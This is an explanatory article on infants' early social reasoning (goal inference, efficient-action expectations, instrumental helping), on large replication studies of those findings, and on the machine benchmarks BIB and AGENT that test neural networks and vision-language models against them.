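# Early social reasoning in artificial agents: inferring goals, anticipating actions and helping

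## What infants understand about others before they speak

Early social reasoning is the ability to tell what someone else is trying to do, expect what they will do next and act on that understanding, as seen in children who cannot yet talk. Psychologists treat it as the basis of theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. Most of what they know comes from experiments with infants in their first two years. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since tried to build the same abilities into machines, and have taken many of their tests from these experiments. The infant findings are therefore used as a standard for judging machines, although some findings are much better established than others.

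An adult drops a marker on the floor and stretches for it but cannot reach it. An 18-month-old who has only just met him picks it up and hands it to him. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) staged this and similar scenes in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, and noted that helping is demanding both cognitively and motivationally.

To help, the child has to recognize that the man's goal is to get the marker, not merely to stretch his arm. The child also has to anticipate that he will keep reaching without getting it, and know what would help, since picking the marker up and keeping it would not. Finally, the child has to want to help, even though it takes some effort and brings no return. Psychologists use the term instrumental helping for acting so that another reaches a practical goal. Here, spontaneous helping means instrumental helping that nobody asked for or rewarded.

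Children do not develop all the components of social reasoning at the same time. At 14 months, toddlers who watch a person reach for one of two objects recognize which one she is trying to get, but they do not help others appropriately until well into their second year. Most infant experiments isolate one component, and inferring goals is the best studied.

### Reading a goal from a reach

Goal inference means working out what another agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Amanda Woodward published the classic demonstration of it in infants in 1998. An infant watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys on a small stage, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right, until the infant loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys. In one test event, the person reaches for the ball, which is now where the bear was. In the other, she reaches for the bear in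 its new place. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) recounts that infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when she reached for the ball, even though her arm moved as it had before. This suggests that they had noticed which toy she was reaching for.

Such tests rely on what psychologists call violation of expectation. The experimenter first shows scenes that let the infant form an expectation, then a plausible and an implausible ending, and times how long the infant looks at each. Looking longer at the implausible ending counts as a sign of surprise.

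Woodward's controls suggest that the infants noticed more than which toy had contact with something. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an inanimate object of about the size and shape of an arm touched the toy, and infants do not link person and toy when the actor simply lets the back of her hand fall on it. Woodward has argued in a review that neither repeated contact nor the way a reach draws attention to a toy readily explains the findings, because infants respond differently depending on whether the agent seems animate and the action seems goal-directed. Many laboratories have repeated the basic result.

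This ability has limits that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up unaided, look at the two test events for equally long; the expectation develops between 3 and 5 months. Infants come to understand actions with several steps later still. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes how toddlers and older infants who see an actor open a box with a toy inside infer that the actor wants the toy, while younger infants do not. Infants' own behaviour changes in parallel. Young infants who are strong enough to pull a blanket towards them still fail to do so when a toy they want sits on it out of reach.

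### Expecting the cheapest route

Knowing someone's goal is little help in predicting their actions without some idea of how people pursue goals. Infants appear to assume that agents take efficient routes. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested this with animated shapes. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. Once the infants had tired of the film, the experimenters removed the barrier and showed two endings. In one, the small circle went straight across, which the infants had not seen before. In the other, it jumped as it had when the barrier was there. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump. A control group had seen the same jump from the start with the barrier out of the way, so the jump had never served a purpose. These infants showed no such difference.

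This result is hard to explain by novelty, because infants looked longer at the ending with the familiar movement. The result also did not depend on showing hands or faces. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) discusses several theorists' suggestion that infants use movement cues when they interpret actions as goal-directed.

Infants who expect the circle to take an efficient path may not attribute wants or beliefs to it. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which traces the same kind of expectation back to 9 months, contrasts two explanations of why a chicken crossed the road, "to get to the other side" and "because it wanted to be on the other side." The first mentions only the result of crossing, while the second mentions the chicken's mental state. An infant who grasps the first kind of explanation can work out which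 path an agent should take, given its goal and the obstacles, without any notion of wanting or believing. The paper argues that explanations in terms of mental states grow out of this simpler "teleological" stance. If that is right, an infant or a machine can pass every test of efficient action and still lack most of a theory of mind.

The effort someone makes to reach a goal can also indicate how much they value it. Someone who climbs a steep hill for one friend but only a gentle slope for another probably prefers the first friend. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants draw this conclusion. The infants first watched familiarisation trials, scenes shown before a test from which an observer can learn how an agent behaves. In these, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but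 turned back at a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. The character reached and refused each target equally often, so only the height it would jump differed. In the test, both targets stood on level ground at the same distance, and the character went to one of them.

| Experiment | Infants | What made the trip costly | Mean look when the character chose the lower-value target | Mean look when it chose the higher-value target |
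|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Barriers of different heights | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| 2 | 24 | Ramps of different steepness | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| 3 | 32 | Gaps of different widths | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach. Liu and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment because each left open an explanation that another ruled out. A jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster, so infants might have tracked distance or speed. The version with ramps controlled for both. Barriers and ramps both make the character go higher, so infants might have learned only that agents climb for things they like. The third version used gaps, which required no climbing. Before it began, the infants saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter, which gave them a reason to see a wide gap as dangerous.

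The consistent results across versions are good evidence that 10-month-olds respond to something like effort, and the researchers registered their prediction for the third version in advance. However, one team ran all three experiments and tested only physical effort. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants weigh other drawbacks of an action, such as risk or the trouble of planning, in the same way, and whether the ability comes from experience or guides infants from the beginning.

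### What a longer look can and cannot establish

Looking time is an indirect measure. An infant may look longer at an ending because it is implausible, but also because it is new or brighter, or because the infant is still taking in the earlier scenes. A good design makes the other explanations predict the opposite result, as Gergely and colleagues did with the old jump, but no design removes them all. Even the direction of the effect is partly a matter of convention. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues predicted that infants would look at the two endings for different lengths of time, but did not predict which one they would look at longer.

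The measure is also noisy. Across the 80 infants in those experiments, looking times for the two endings differed by a little over 5 seconds on average, while the standard deviation for each ending was about 14 seconds. Such data can show that a group of infants told the endings apart, but they reveal very little about any one infant. An infant who looks equally long at both endings may have noticed the difference and found neither interesting.

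Psychologists disagree about how serious this is. Zimmer's (2025) doctoral dissertation on how to measure these abilities, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites two articles from 2022. In the title of one, Markus Paulus answers "Not anymore" to the question of whether infant psychology should rely on the method. The other, by Stahl and Kibbe, is about the method's construct validity, or whether it measures what its users take it to measure. The question also matters for AI, because the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a later set of animated tests for machines, uses the same logic.

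### Helping at 18 months

An infant who hands over a marker gives much plainer evidence than one who stares at it. Warneken and Tomasello tested 24 infants of 18 months on ten tasks, in each of which a male experimenter had trouble reaching a goal. The tasks fell into four kinds:

- **Objects out of reach.** He drops a marker by accident and reaches for it in vain.
- **Physical obstacles.** He wants to put magazines into a cabinet, but the doors are closed and he bumps into them.
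- **Wrong results.** A book slips off as he tries to place it on top of a stack.
- **Wrong means.** A spoon falls through a hole in a box, and he tries to grasp it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side.

Children of this age like to pick things up and put them back where they were. To rule out these explanations for apparent helping, Warneken and Tomasello paired every task with a control in which much the same thing happened but the adult had no problem. For instance, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose, or placed the book beside the stack as if he wanted it there. Each child saw five tasks in the problem version and five in the control version, so the researchers could compare 12 children with 12 others on each task.

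The children performed the helpful act significantly more often in the problem version in six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, and 22 of the 24 children helped at least once. For the first ten seconds the experimenter looked only at the object. He then began to glance at the child as well, and after twenty seconds he also named the problem ("My marker!"). Children gave 84 per cent of their help within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or spoken, and they received no praise or reward for it.

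The controls link the helping to the man's goal, since the children responded less to the same marker on the same floor when he had thrown it there. They do not show why the children cared about his goal. Warneken and Tomasello thought parental training was unlikely to explain everything, because 18-month-olds have had little verbal encouragement to help, many of the tasks would have been new to them, and the man was a stranger. The four tasks without a significant difference show that children of this age do not help in every situation that an adult would recognise as a problem.

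The same researchers gave slightly modified versions of the tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees aged 36 to 54 months, with a familiar caretaker in the adult's role. In the reaching tasks, each chimpanzee had 13 chances to fetch an object when the caretaker needed it and 13 in a control condition. The first chimpanzee fetched the object 5 times when the caretaker needed it and never in the control. The second did so 10 times and 3 times, respectively, and the third 9 times and never. They did not help reliably in the obstacle, wrong-result and wrong-means tasks, even after the researchers added two tasks with a more obvious problem and more time to respond.

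Warneken and Tomasello concluded that human infants and chimpanzees are both willing to help but differ in how well they can tell what help someone needs. An outstretched arm shows both what the person wants and how to help, whereas a closed cabinet makes both harder to work out. The study's three chimpanzees are too few to generalize from, and people had previously rewarded them for handing over objects they already held, though not for fetching objects that were out of reach. The comparison is still useful to designers of helpful agents because it suggests that an agent may be motivated to help but fail if it doesn't understand what help is needed.

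### What held up in large replications

Infant studies are small, so since the late 2010s psychologists have run studies jointly across laboratories to find out which results replicate. The finding that infants infer goals from reaches has been repeated independently many times and is about as secure as any in the field. Other researchers have widely used the barrier films to study efficient action, and control conditions support the helping results. Two bolder claims have held up less well: that infants prefer those who help others, and that toddlers keep track of what another person knows or believes.

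The claim that infants prefer helpers goes back to a 2007 study by Hamlin and colleagues. Infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill, while one figure pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered the two figures, the infants mostly reached for the helper. Researchers later used this scene in computational accounts of helping. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents and published the results as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). The teams tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the figures pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it upwards. Neither result was reliably different from chance.

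*Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published the same year, withdrew one exploratory finding, that infants who had lost interest during the opening scenes were more likely to choose the upward-pushing figure. That finding resulted from a mistake in setting up the statistical model. The main result and the conclusions stand. The consortium interprets them as a sign that infants' preference for helpers is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

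Defenders of early competence reply that infants who don't prefer the helper may have failed to understand what the helped character was trying to do. Infants can judge a helper only if they grasp that goal, and Woo's work on boxes and blankets shows that this understanding develops unevenly. Other evidence comes from electrical recordings of infants' brains as they watch a character struggle to open a box while others help or hinder it. The recordings show a stronger response to hinderers in a component that researchers associate with social processing, but no such difference in one associated with attention. That would mean infants can tell helpers from hinderers, but not necessarily that they prefer either.

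The second claim concerns belief, and much of its support came from anticipatory looking, in which an eye tracker records where a child looks just before an agent acts. In an influential 2007 study, a woman watched a puppet hide a ball, then turned away while the puppet removed it. Two-year-olds looked towards the place where she would wrongly expect to find it. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 160 children, using the original films and working with two of the original researchers. Of the 90 children with usable data, 49 looked to the correct side in the warm-up trial, where the woman had seen everything and had no false belief. Of those 49, only 22 looked to the correct side when her belief was false. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the films do not reliably make children predict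 anything, and therefore cannot show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

A second ManyBabies project tried to fix the method before testing belief again. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) asked a simpler question, whether toddlers distinguish an agent who knows something from one who does not. The full manuscript, reprinted by Zimmer, describes new films in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The tunnel is opaque, so a child who expects the bear to follow the mouse should look at the exit next to the mouse's box before the bear comes out. In the pilots, 68 and 69 per cent of toddlers' first looks went to the correct exit. Toddlers in the main study also anticipated correctly, though less well as the warm-up trials went on.

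In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other while the bear either watched or was away. As predicted, adults spent about 20 percentage points more of their looking time on the mouse's side when the bear knew where the mouse was than when it did not. The 521 toddlers did the reverse, looking at the mouse's side about 10 points more when the bear did not know. For the toddlers, the analysis favoured a real difference between the two conditions over no difference by a factor of about 21. Evidence from the other measure, the direction of the first look, was too weak to count either way.

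Nobody has a good explanation for the negative result yet, and Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the task kept them from showing it. Before seeing the data, the team had warned against reading too much into a negative result. Their films included several hiding steps to match later tests of belief, and a simpler film might have suited toddlers better. Some of the best-known defenders of early competence, including Renée Baillargeon, helped design the study, so nobody can dismiss it as the work of sceptics.

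Infants may track beliefs before the age of two, but this still needs a reliable demonstration. Defenders of the claim are right that a failed test does not prove an ability absent, but the same argument could be used to defend any claim against any result. Infants demonstrably infer goals and expect efficient action in their first year, so a machine can be compared with them on those abilities. The evidence from infants does not provide an equally firm benchmark for understanding knowledge and belief.

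### The machine-learning terms

Liu and colleagues described their infants' reasoning in a mathematical form that also supplies most of the vocabulary for building machines. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a child, a robot or an animated circle. A reward is a number that says how good an outcome is for that agent. Liu and colleagues suppose that agents try to maximise the reward of the state they reach minus the cost of the action that gets them there:

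U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Suppose an agent values a triangle at 5 and a square at 1, and reaching them takes 3 and 2 units of effort, respectively. Subtracting effort from value gives 2 for the triangle and −1 for the square, so the agent will probably go to the triangle. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This agent's policy gives going to the triangle a high probability and going to the square a low one.

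An observer sees the actions and has to recover the rewards and costs behind them. The prior is what the observer believes about them before watching, and the posterior is what the observer believes afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) · P(R, C)

The last term is the prior. The term before it is the probability that the agent would act as it did given those rewards and costs, and the product of the two is proportional to the posterior. In the barrier films, the character accepts a medium barrier for one target but refuses a high one, so that target's reward probably lies between those two costs. The other target's reward probably lies between the low and medium costs, so the observer can rank the targets. Liu and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues, and only the full model accounted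 for all the infant findings they considered.

Finally, an agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. A program rewarded for every marker it returned would learn to return markers. This would not show spontaneous helping, because the children who picked up the marker got nothing for it.

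## Tests for machines built from infant experiments

Violation-of-expectation experiments can test computer programs as well as infants. Researchers show a program the same scenes and, instead of timing its gaze, measure surprise by how badly it predicted each ending. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) built a large set of animated scenes to test programs this way, and infants can watch the scenes too. They wanted to avoid two weaknesses of earlier tests for machines. Some tests contained fewer than 100 scenes, too few to train a neural network. Others used the same kind of scene for training and testing, so a program could score well without learning anything general.

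BIB tests goals, preferences and efficient action. It leaves out knowledge and belief, where the evidence from infants is shakiest anyway.

### One episode from start to finish

The scenes show a 10-by-10 grid from above, where simple coloured shapes without eyes or limbs move around black blocks that serve as walls. The style goes back to a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers readily see a large triangle chasing a small triangle and a circle.

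An episode of BIB's preference task begins with eight familiarisation trials. In each, an agent starts from the same cell and moves to one of two objects, for example a heart on the left rather than a disc on the right. The heart stays in roughly the same part of the grid throughout. The test uses the two object positions from one of these trials but swaps the objects. In the plausible ending, the agent goes to the heart in its new place, while in the implausible one it repeats its old route and reaches the disc. This is Woodward's experiment with the bear and the ball, seen from above and with a moving shape in place of a hand.

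Each ending then has to yield a single number. One of the networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested, a model that predicts video, produces it in four steps:

1. It reads the eight familiarisation trials at three frames per second, reduces each to a list of 16 numbers, and averages the eight lists into one description of the agent.
2. It combines this description with the current frame of the test trial and predicts the next frame.
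3. The researchers compare the predicted frame with the real one, pixel by pixel, and average the squared differences. The result is the prediction error for that frame.
4. The largest error in the trial counts as the model's surprise at that ending.

Suppose the model's largest error is 0.004 when the agent goes to the heart and 0.007 when it goes to the disc. The disc is the implausible ending and produced more surprise, so the model gets this pair right. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Each task has 1,000 pairs.

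Gandhi and colleagues chose to use the largest error in each trial. The alternatives they tried, such as the average error over the whole trial, consistently gave lower scores, so the published figures, if anything, overstate how well the networks did.

Before the test, the networks train on 28,000 background episodes, a fifth of which the researchers hold back to check what the networks have learned. In 10,000 of them, an agent navigates to a single object. In another 10,000, an agent repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects, both right next to it. In 4,000, a second agent takes over partway through, and in the last 4,000, an agent locked in a small area uses a key to get out. No agent travels any distance to a preferred object in training, so in the test a network has to combine what it learned about preferences with what it learned about finding a route.

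### Which shortcuts the endings rule out

In most BIB tasks, the implausible ending looks more like the familiarisation trials than the plausible one does, so a program that only registers how familiar a scene looks will tend to get the pair wrong. In the preference task, this design detects programs that remember a place or a route. Each of the other tasks tests for a different shortcut.

In the multiple-agents task, one agent always picks the same object, although the objects now appear all over the grid. At test, either this agent or a newcomer goes to the other object. This choice is surprising only from the first agent, because the observer has never seen the newcomer's preferences. A program that had learned only that one object gets all the visits would rate both cases as equally surprising and score about 50 per cent.

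**Inaccessible goals.** After similar opening scenes, the agent goes to the object it had always ignored. In one ending, this makes sense because walls now surround its usual choice. In the other, the agent could reach either object. The test detects programs that expect the agent to head for its usual choice even when it can't reach it.

**Instrumental actions.** During familiarisation, a green barrier surrounds the object. The agent fetches a key, puts it in a lock to remove the barrier, and then goes to the object. An observer could take this for a fixed routine, or could understand that the agent wants the object and needs the key only to reach it. BIB distinguishes these interpretations with three kinds of test. In the first, the barrier is gone, and in the second, it is present but doesn't block the object. Either way, the agent doesn't need the key and should go straight to the object.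 In the third, the agent goes to the key in both endings, but the barrier blocks the object in only one of them.

**Efficiency.** The agent detours around a wall during familiarisation, and at test the wall has gone or moved. Gergely and colleagues used the same idea in their films of a jumping circle. In the first version, the inefficient path is the one the agent took before, so a program can't pass by expecting whatever looks familiar. In the second, the inefficient path takes as long as the efficient one, so the length of the film doesn't distinguish them. The third version compares two agents that both take a needless detour at test. One moved efficiently during familiarisation, and the other made detours even then, with no wall in its way. Only the first agent's detour counts as surprising in the benchmark, so a program that expects every agent to move efficiently will fail.

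### How the first neural networks scored

Gandhi and colleagues reported three networks in full. Two of them learn to predict an agent's next move from recorded examples, a method called behaviour cloning. The simpler one averages separate moments from the familiarisation trials, without regard to their order. The other is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The third network, the video model, is also recurrent. All three follow the design of ToMnet, a 2018 network for predicting what agents will do from their past behaviour.

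| Task | Recurrent video model | Recurrent action model | Simple action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6% | 48.3% | 26.3% |
| Multiple agents | 50.3% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0% | 81.6% | 76.9% |
| Efficiency: familiar path | 99.2% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Efficiency: equal duration | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 50.1% | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| *Efficiency, average* | 83.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
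| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 77.0% | 78.2% | 55.2% |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9% | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| *Instrumental, average* | 79.9% | 77.9% | 67.0% |

The averages for efficiency, between 82 and 89 per cent, combine strong and weak results. The networks were nearly perfect at predicting that an agent takes the shortest path. But the two recurrent networks' surprise at a detour was about the same whether the agent had always made detours or never had. They had learned how agents in this grid usually move, but made little or no use of an individual agent's past behaviour.

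The preference scores support the same conclusion. The two recurrent networks predicted in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object. The designers had made sure that preferred objects were not consistently nearer or farther away, so this rule yields a score near 50 per cent. The rule also explains the failure with multiple agents, since a network must detect the first agent's preference before it can avoid attributing that preference to the second.

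The simple action model's score of 26.3 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, is evidence that it learned the wrong rule. During familiarisation, "it goes to the heart" and "it goes to the left" describe the agent equally well. After the objects swap places, a network that has learned the object will rate a move to the disc as more surprising, while one that has learned the place will rate a move to the heart as more surprising and get the pair wrong. If the model judged by place in a share p of the pairs and guessed in the rest, its score would be (1 − p)/2, so 26.3 per cent would mean that it judged by place in a little under half of them.

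The higher scores on the remaining tasks also need careful interpretation. On inaccessible goals, the video model scored 74 per cent, yet it often predicted that the agent would go to the walled-off object. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, suggested how a model could do well here without any notion of preference. If it has learned that agents go to objects and that walls block them, it can predict the agent's move more easily when one object is walled off, because only one destination remains. With two objects within reach, it is less certain and makes larger errors.

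On instrumental actions, the networks mostly predicted that the agent would go straight to the object. Their scores fell from about 99 per cent with no barrier to between 47 and 63 per cent when a barrier blocked the way, because the agent then had to go around it. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the barrier surrounded the agent in training but the object at test, so what the networks learned about barriers may not have carried over.

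### Eleven-month-olds take the same test

BIB's designers took the correct answers from earlier infant studies, most of which used live actors or richer animations. Stojnić and colleagues were the first to test whether infants would respond the same way to BIB's films, which show coloured shapes from above. They showed the films to 11-month-olds at home over Zoom. Parents kept their eyes closed, and an experimenter who could not tell which ending was playing recorded when the infant looked at the screen.

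The first experiment tested 26 infants on preference and efficiency, the two tasks with the most consistent results in earlier research, with 24 sessions for each. Infants looked longer at the implausible ending in both tasks. The second experiment, which the team registered in advance, tested 58 infants on six tasks, and 32 of them completed all six. The table gives its results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if infants treated the two endings alike. Psychologists usually call a value below 0.05 significant.

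| Task | Sessions | Did infants look longer at the implausible ending? | p | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for an object | 48 | Yes | 0.049 | One expected the old place, two expected neither |
| Multiple agents | 49 | No, if anything the reverse | 0.071 | No difference |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | No | 0.891 | Video model more surprised by the implausible ending |
| Efficient agent | 47 | Yes | 0.008 | Same pattern as infants, but stronger |
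| Inefficient agent | 49 | Not reliably | 0.119 | No expectation of efficiency |
| Instrumental action | 48 | No | 0.853 | Apparent success, but only when the barrier was absent |

The preference result in the second experiment is barely significant, but it deserves more confidence than that suggests because the first experiment gave the same result and many studies of reaching are consistent with it. Across all six tasks combined, infants did not look reliably longer at the implausible endings.

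On four of the six tasks, the infants did not clearly show the pattern that earlier studies would suggest. Stojnić and colleagues think the films may be part of the reason. In the task with multiple agents, a new agent appears in the plausible ending, and infants may have stared at it simply because it was new. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls change between familiarisation and test, and infants may have taken the changed grid for a different place where the agent's old preference need not hold. The key and lock were unfamiliar, whereas infants who understood tool use in earlier studies had either known the tool already, such as a cloth that brings a toy closer, or had a chance to handle it first.

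These explanations are plausible but untested. A machine with a perfect score on BIB would match what the infant literature predicts but differ from the infants who took the test.

How infants treat inefficient agents is less settled than the paper suggests. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in new surroundings, because infants' reactions to the inefficient and efficient agents did not differ significantly. But infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient agent's detour either, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference between the two tasks. In 2021 the team wrote that the networks extended the expectation of efficiency too far, to agents that had never been efficient, whereas the 2023 paper reports that the networks had no such expectation. This difference may arise because the 2021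 score compares an efficient agent with an inefficient one, while the 2023 task seems to follow a single inefficient agent.

The team put infants' looking times and the networks' surprise on a common scale and calculated the typical gap between them across the six tasks. The gap was 0.297 for the video model, 0.319 for the recurrent action model and 0.492 for the simple one. A hypothetical observer that is never surprised had a gap of 0.143, closer to the infants than any of the networks. This counts against the networks less than it seems to, because infants' looking times differ little between endings on average, so any observer with mild reactions will come close to them. A network that is strongly surprised by a detour gets a larger gap, even though infants also find detours surprising. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The clearest difference is on preference, where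 infants expected the agent to go to the object and no network did.

### AGENT, a parallel benchmark checked against adults

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, published a similar benchmark at about the same time. Several of the psychologists behind the study of barriers, ramps and gaps helped to build it. Its scenes are three-dimensional animations in which a simple figure moves towards objects past walls, ramps and pits. They fall into four scenarios:

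- **Goal preferences.** The agent has repeatedly chosen one object over another, and at test the observer should expect the same choice.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent should take the cheapest route that the obstacles allow.
- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent makes a detour or a jump behind a screen that hides part of the scene. The screen then comes down. An observer who assumes efficiency should expect to see an obstacle there and be surprised by empty ground.
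- **Cost and reward.** The agent has accepted more effort for one object than for another, and the observer should infer which one it values more, as the 10-month-olds did in the study by Liu and colleagues.

The last two go beyond BIB because the observer must use an action to infer something it cannot see. BIB covers multiple agents, inaccessible goals, tools and irrational agents, none of which AGENT covers.

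The benchmarks also compare machines with different groups of people. Shu and colleagues asked adults to rate how surprising each ending was, and the adults rated the implausible endings higher. These ratings confirm that the scenes are clear and provide a human score to aim for. They provide little evidence about infants, who cannot give ratings and may not follow the same scenes.

BIB has one fixed split between training and test, whereas AGENT has many, each leaving something out of training, such as one type of trial or a whole scenario. Comparing a model's scores across these splits shows how much its success depends on having seen the same kind of scene before. Shu and colleagues tested two models this way. One was a neural network in the ToMnet family. The other was a Bayesian model that plans routes itself and infers which goal would make the observed route sensible, an approach called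 inverse planning. The network did well on the types of trial it had trained on and much less well on others. The Bayesian model, which already contained a planner and some knowledge of physics, did far better on unfamiliar types and came close to the adults' performance. Shu and colleagues concluded that passing such tests at a human level requires some representation of how agents plan, whether learned or built in.

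That conclusion is limited because, in the main results, both models received the exact position of every object and agent, so neither had to find them in the images. BIB's networks worked from video frames. Gandhi and colleagues noted that behaviour cloning scored worse on BIB than on AGENT and attributed this to BIB's larger gap between training and test. That gap probably matters, but having to find the objects and agents in the frames might also have lowered the scores.

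### What a score leaves open

The simple displays make it possible to generate thousands of scenes and control each detail. They also remove most of the cues infants normally use, such as faces, gaze, sound and the look of a reaching hand, so a failure may come from not recognising the shapes as agents. The networks' performance also depends heavily on the drawing style. Gandhi and colleagues retrained the video model on three-dimensional versions of the scenes, viewed at an angle. Its score on the familiar-path version of the efficiency task fell from 99.2 to 66.3 per cent, and on inaccessible goals from 74 to 40. The agents' behaviour had not changed, so the network's success in two dimensions owed much to a view in which paths are easy to predict pixel by pixel. New objects in the two-dimensional scenes lowered its scores less, although the inaccessible-goal score still fell to 61.7 per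 cent.

BIB's and AGENT's training episodes contain only plausible endings. This rule is sensible because a network trained on labelled examples of both kinds could learn to spot whatever visual detail separates them, and infants have no such labels. But the rule also makes failures harder to interpret, because they may depend on which plausible scenes the designers chose. In BIB's training episodes, preferred objects lie next to the agent and trials are shorter than in the test. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the recurrent networks had trouble with the longer sequences. If so, the score of 48 per cent on preference may partly reflect a difficulty with length. When the team retrained the networks for the 2023 study, the recurrent action model also did about ten times worse than the simple one on the preference training episodes, so it had learned less that it could apply in the test.

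The amount of training complicates the comparison in the other direction, because an infant sees eight short films before the test and the networks see tens of thousands. But the infant has also spent 11 months watching people. Nobody knows how much of that experience the networks' background episodes replace, and the designers allow models to have other training or built-in knowledge.

The benchmarks also exclude some methods. BIB gives a model only recordings. Standard forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, need to try out actions in the environment, so Gandhi and colleagues did not test them. The restriction makes for a fair comparison with infants, who also only watch, but low scores for three networks do not show how the excluded methods would perform.

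Prediction error may be higher for the implausible ending for reasons unrelated to what makes it implausible. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) examined this problem for intuitive physics, using films in which objects vanish or change in impossible ways. They marked where and when each impossible event became visible, and compared a model's surprise there with its surprise over the whole predicted part of the film. For one video model at an early stage of training, the verdict differed between the two measures on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7 per cent). In 19 of those, the model was right overall but wrong at the impossible event.

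That model scored slightly below chance on both measures, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Xu and Cai also report a more worrying result. When they counted surprise over the whole frame, a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children scored about 80 per cent on whether objects move continuously. It scored about 54 per cent when they counted surprise only at the violation, so much of its apparent success came from other parts of the frame.

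Nobody seems to have done the same for BIB or AGENT. BIB uses the error from the worst frame, which helps locate surprise in time, but that error still covers the whole frame. The two endings of a BIB pair often differ in more than plausibility, for instance in how far the agent travels or which object it covers when it arrives. Many such differences should average out over 1,000 varied pairs, and the designers controlled for two that might not, path and duration.

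Looking time is also an imperfect measure, but it at least reflects attention. A network is trained to reduce its prediction error, and calling that error surprise is an analogy. Low error on plausible endings and high error on implausible ones show that the network's predictions match how agents behave, but not whether it makes those predictions by representing a goal.

### Newer models

Researchers have since tested BIB on a Bayesian model that nearly solves it and on more recent types of neural network. A successor with eight tasks adds scenes of helping and hindering. Nobody appears to have published BIB or AGENT scores for the large general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. One obstacle is that both benchmarks need a number for how unexpected each ending is, and companies usually let outsiders see only a model's answers. A researcher could ask the model which of two endings is more likely,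 but that would be a different test from the one given to the infants and the early networks.

The closest published evidence comes from *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning* (Treger and Ullman, 2025), whose latest version includes models from early 2026. Treger and Ullman made short films in the style of Woodward's experiment and showed them to 200 adults and eight vision-language models, which take images or video with text and answer in text. In half the films, an animate figure such as a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects, which then swap places. The observer chooses which of two pictures is more likely to come next, and the correct one shows the figure going to the same object in its new place. In the other half, a pendulum knocks a lifeless thing, such as a ball, towards one object, and the correct picture shows it going to the same place as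 before.

| Observer | Animate figure: follows the object | Lifeless thing: same place as before |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% |

The other four models, most of them older, scored between 35 and 60 per cent in both conditions. Of the four in the table, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from adults in either condition. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the old place for 63 per cent of the animate figures, the same error that put BIB's simple action model below chance. It chose the old place far more often for lifeless things, so it did distinguish a girl from a ball. GPT-5.2 often made the opposite error, predicting that lifeless things would follow the object. Both conditions are needed to detect this error, because a model that always followed the object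 would have scored 100 per cent in the animate condition.

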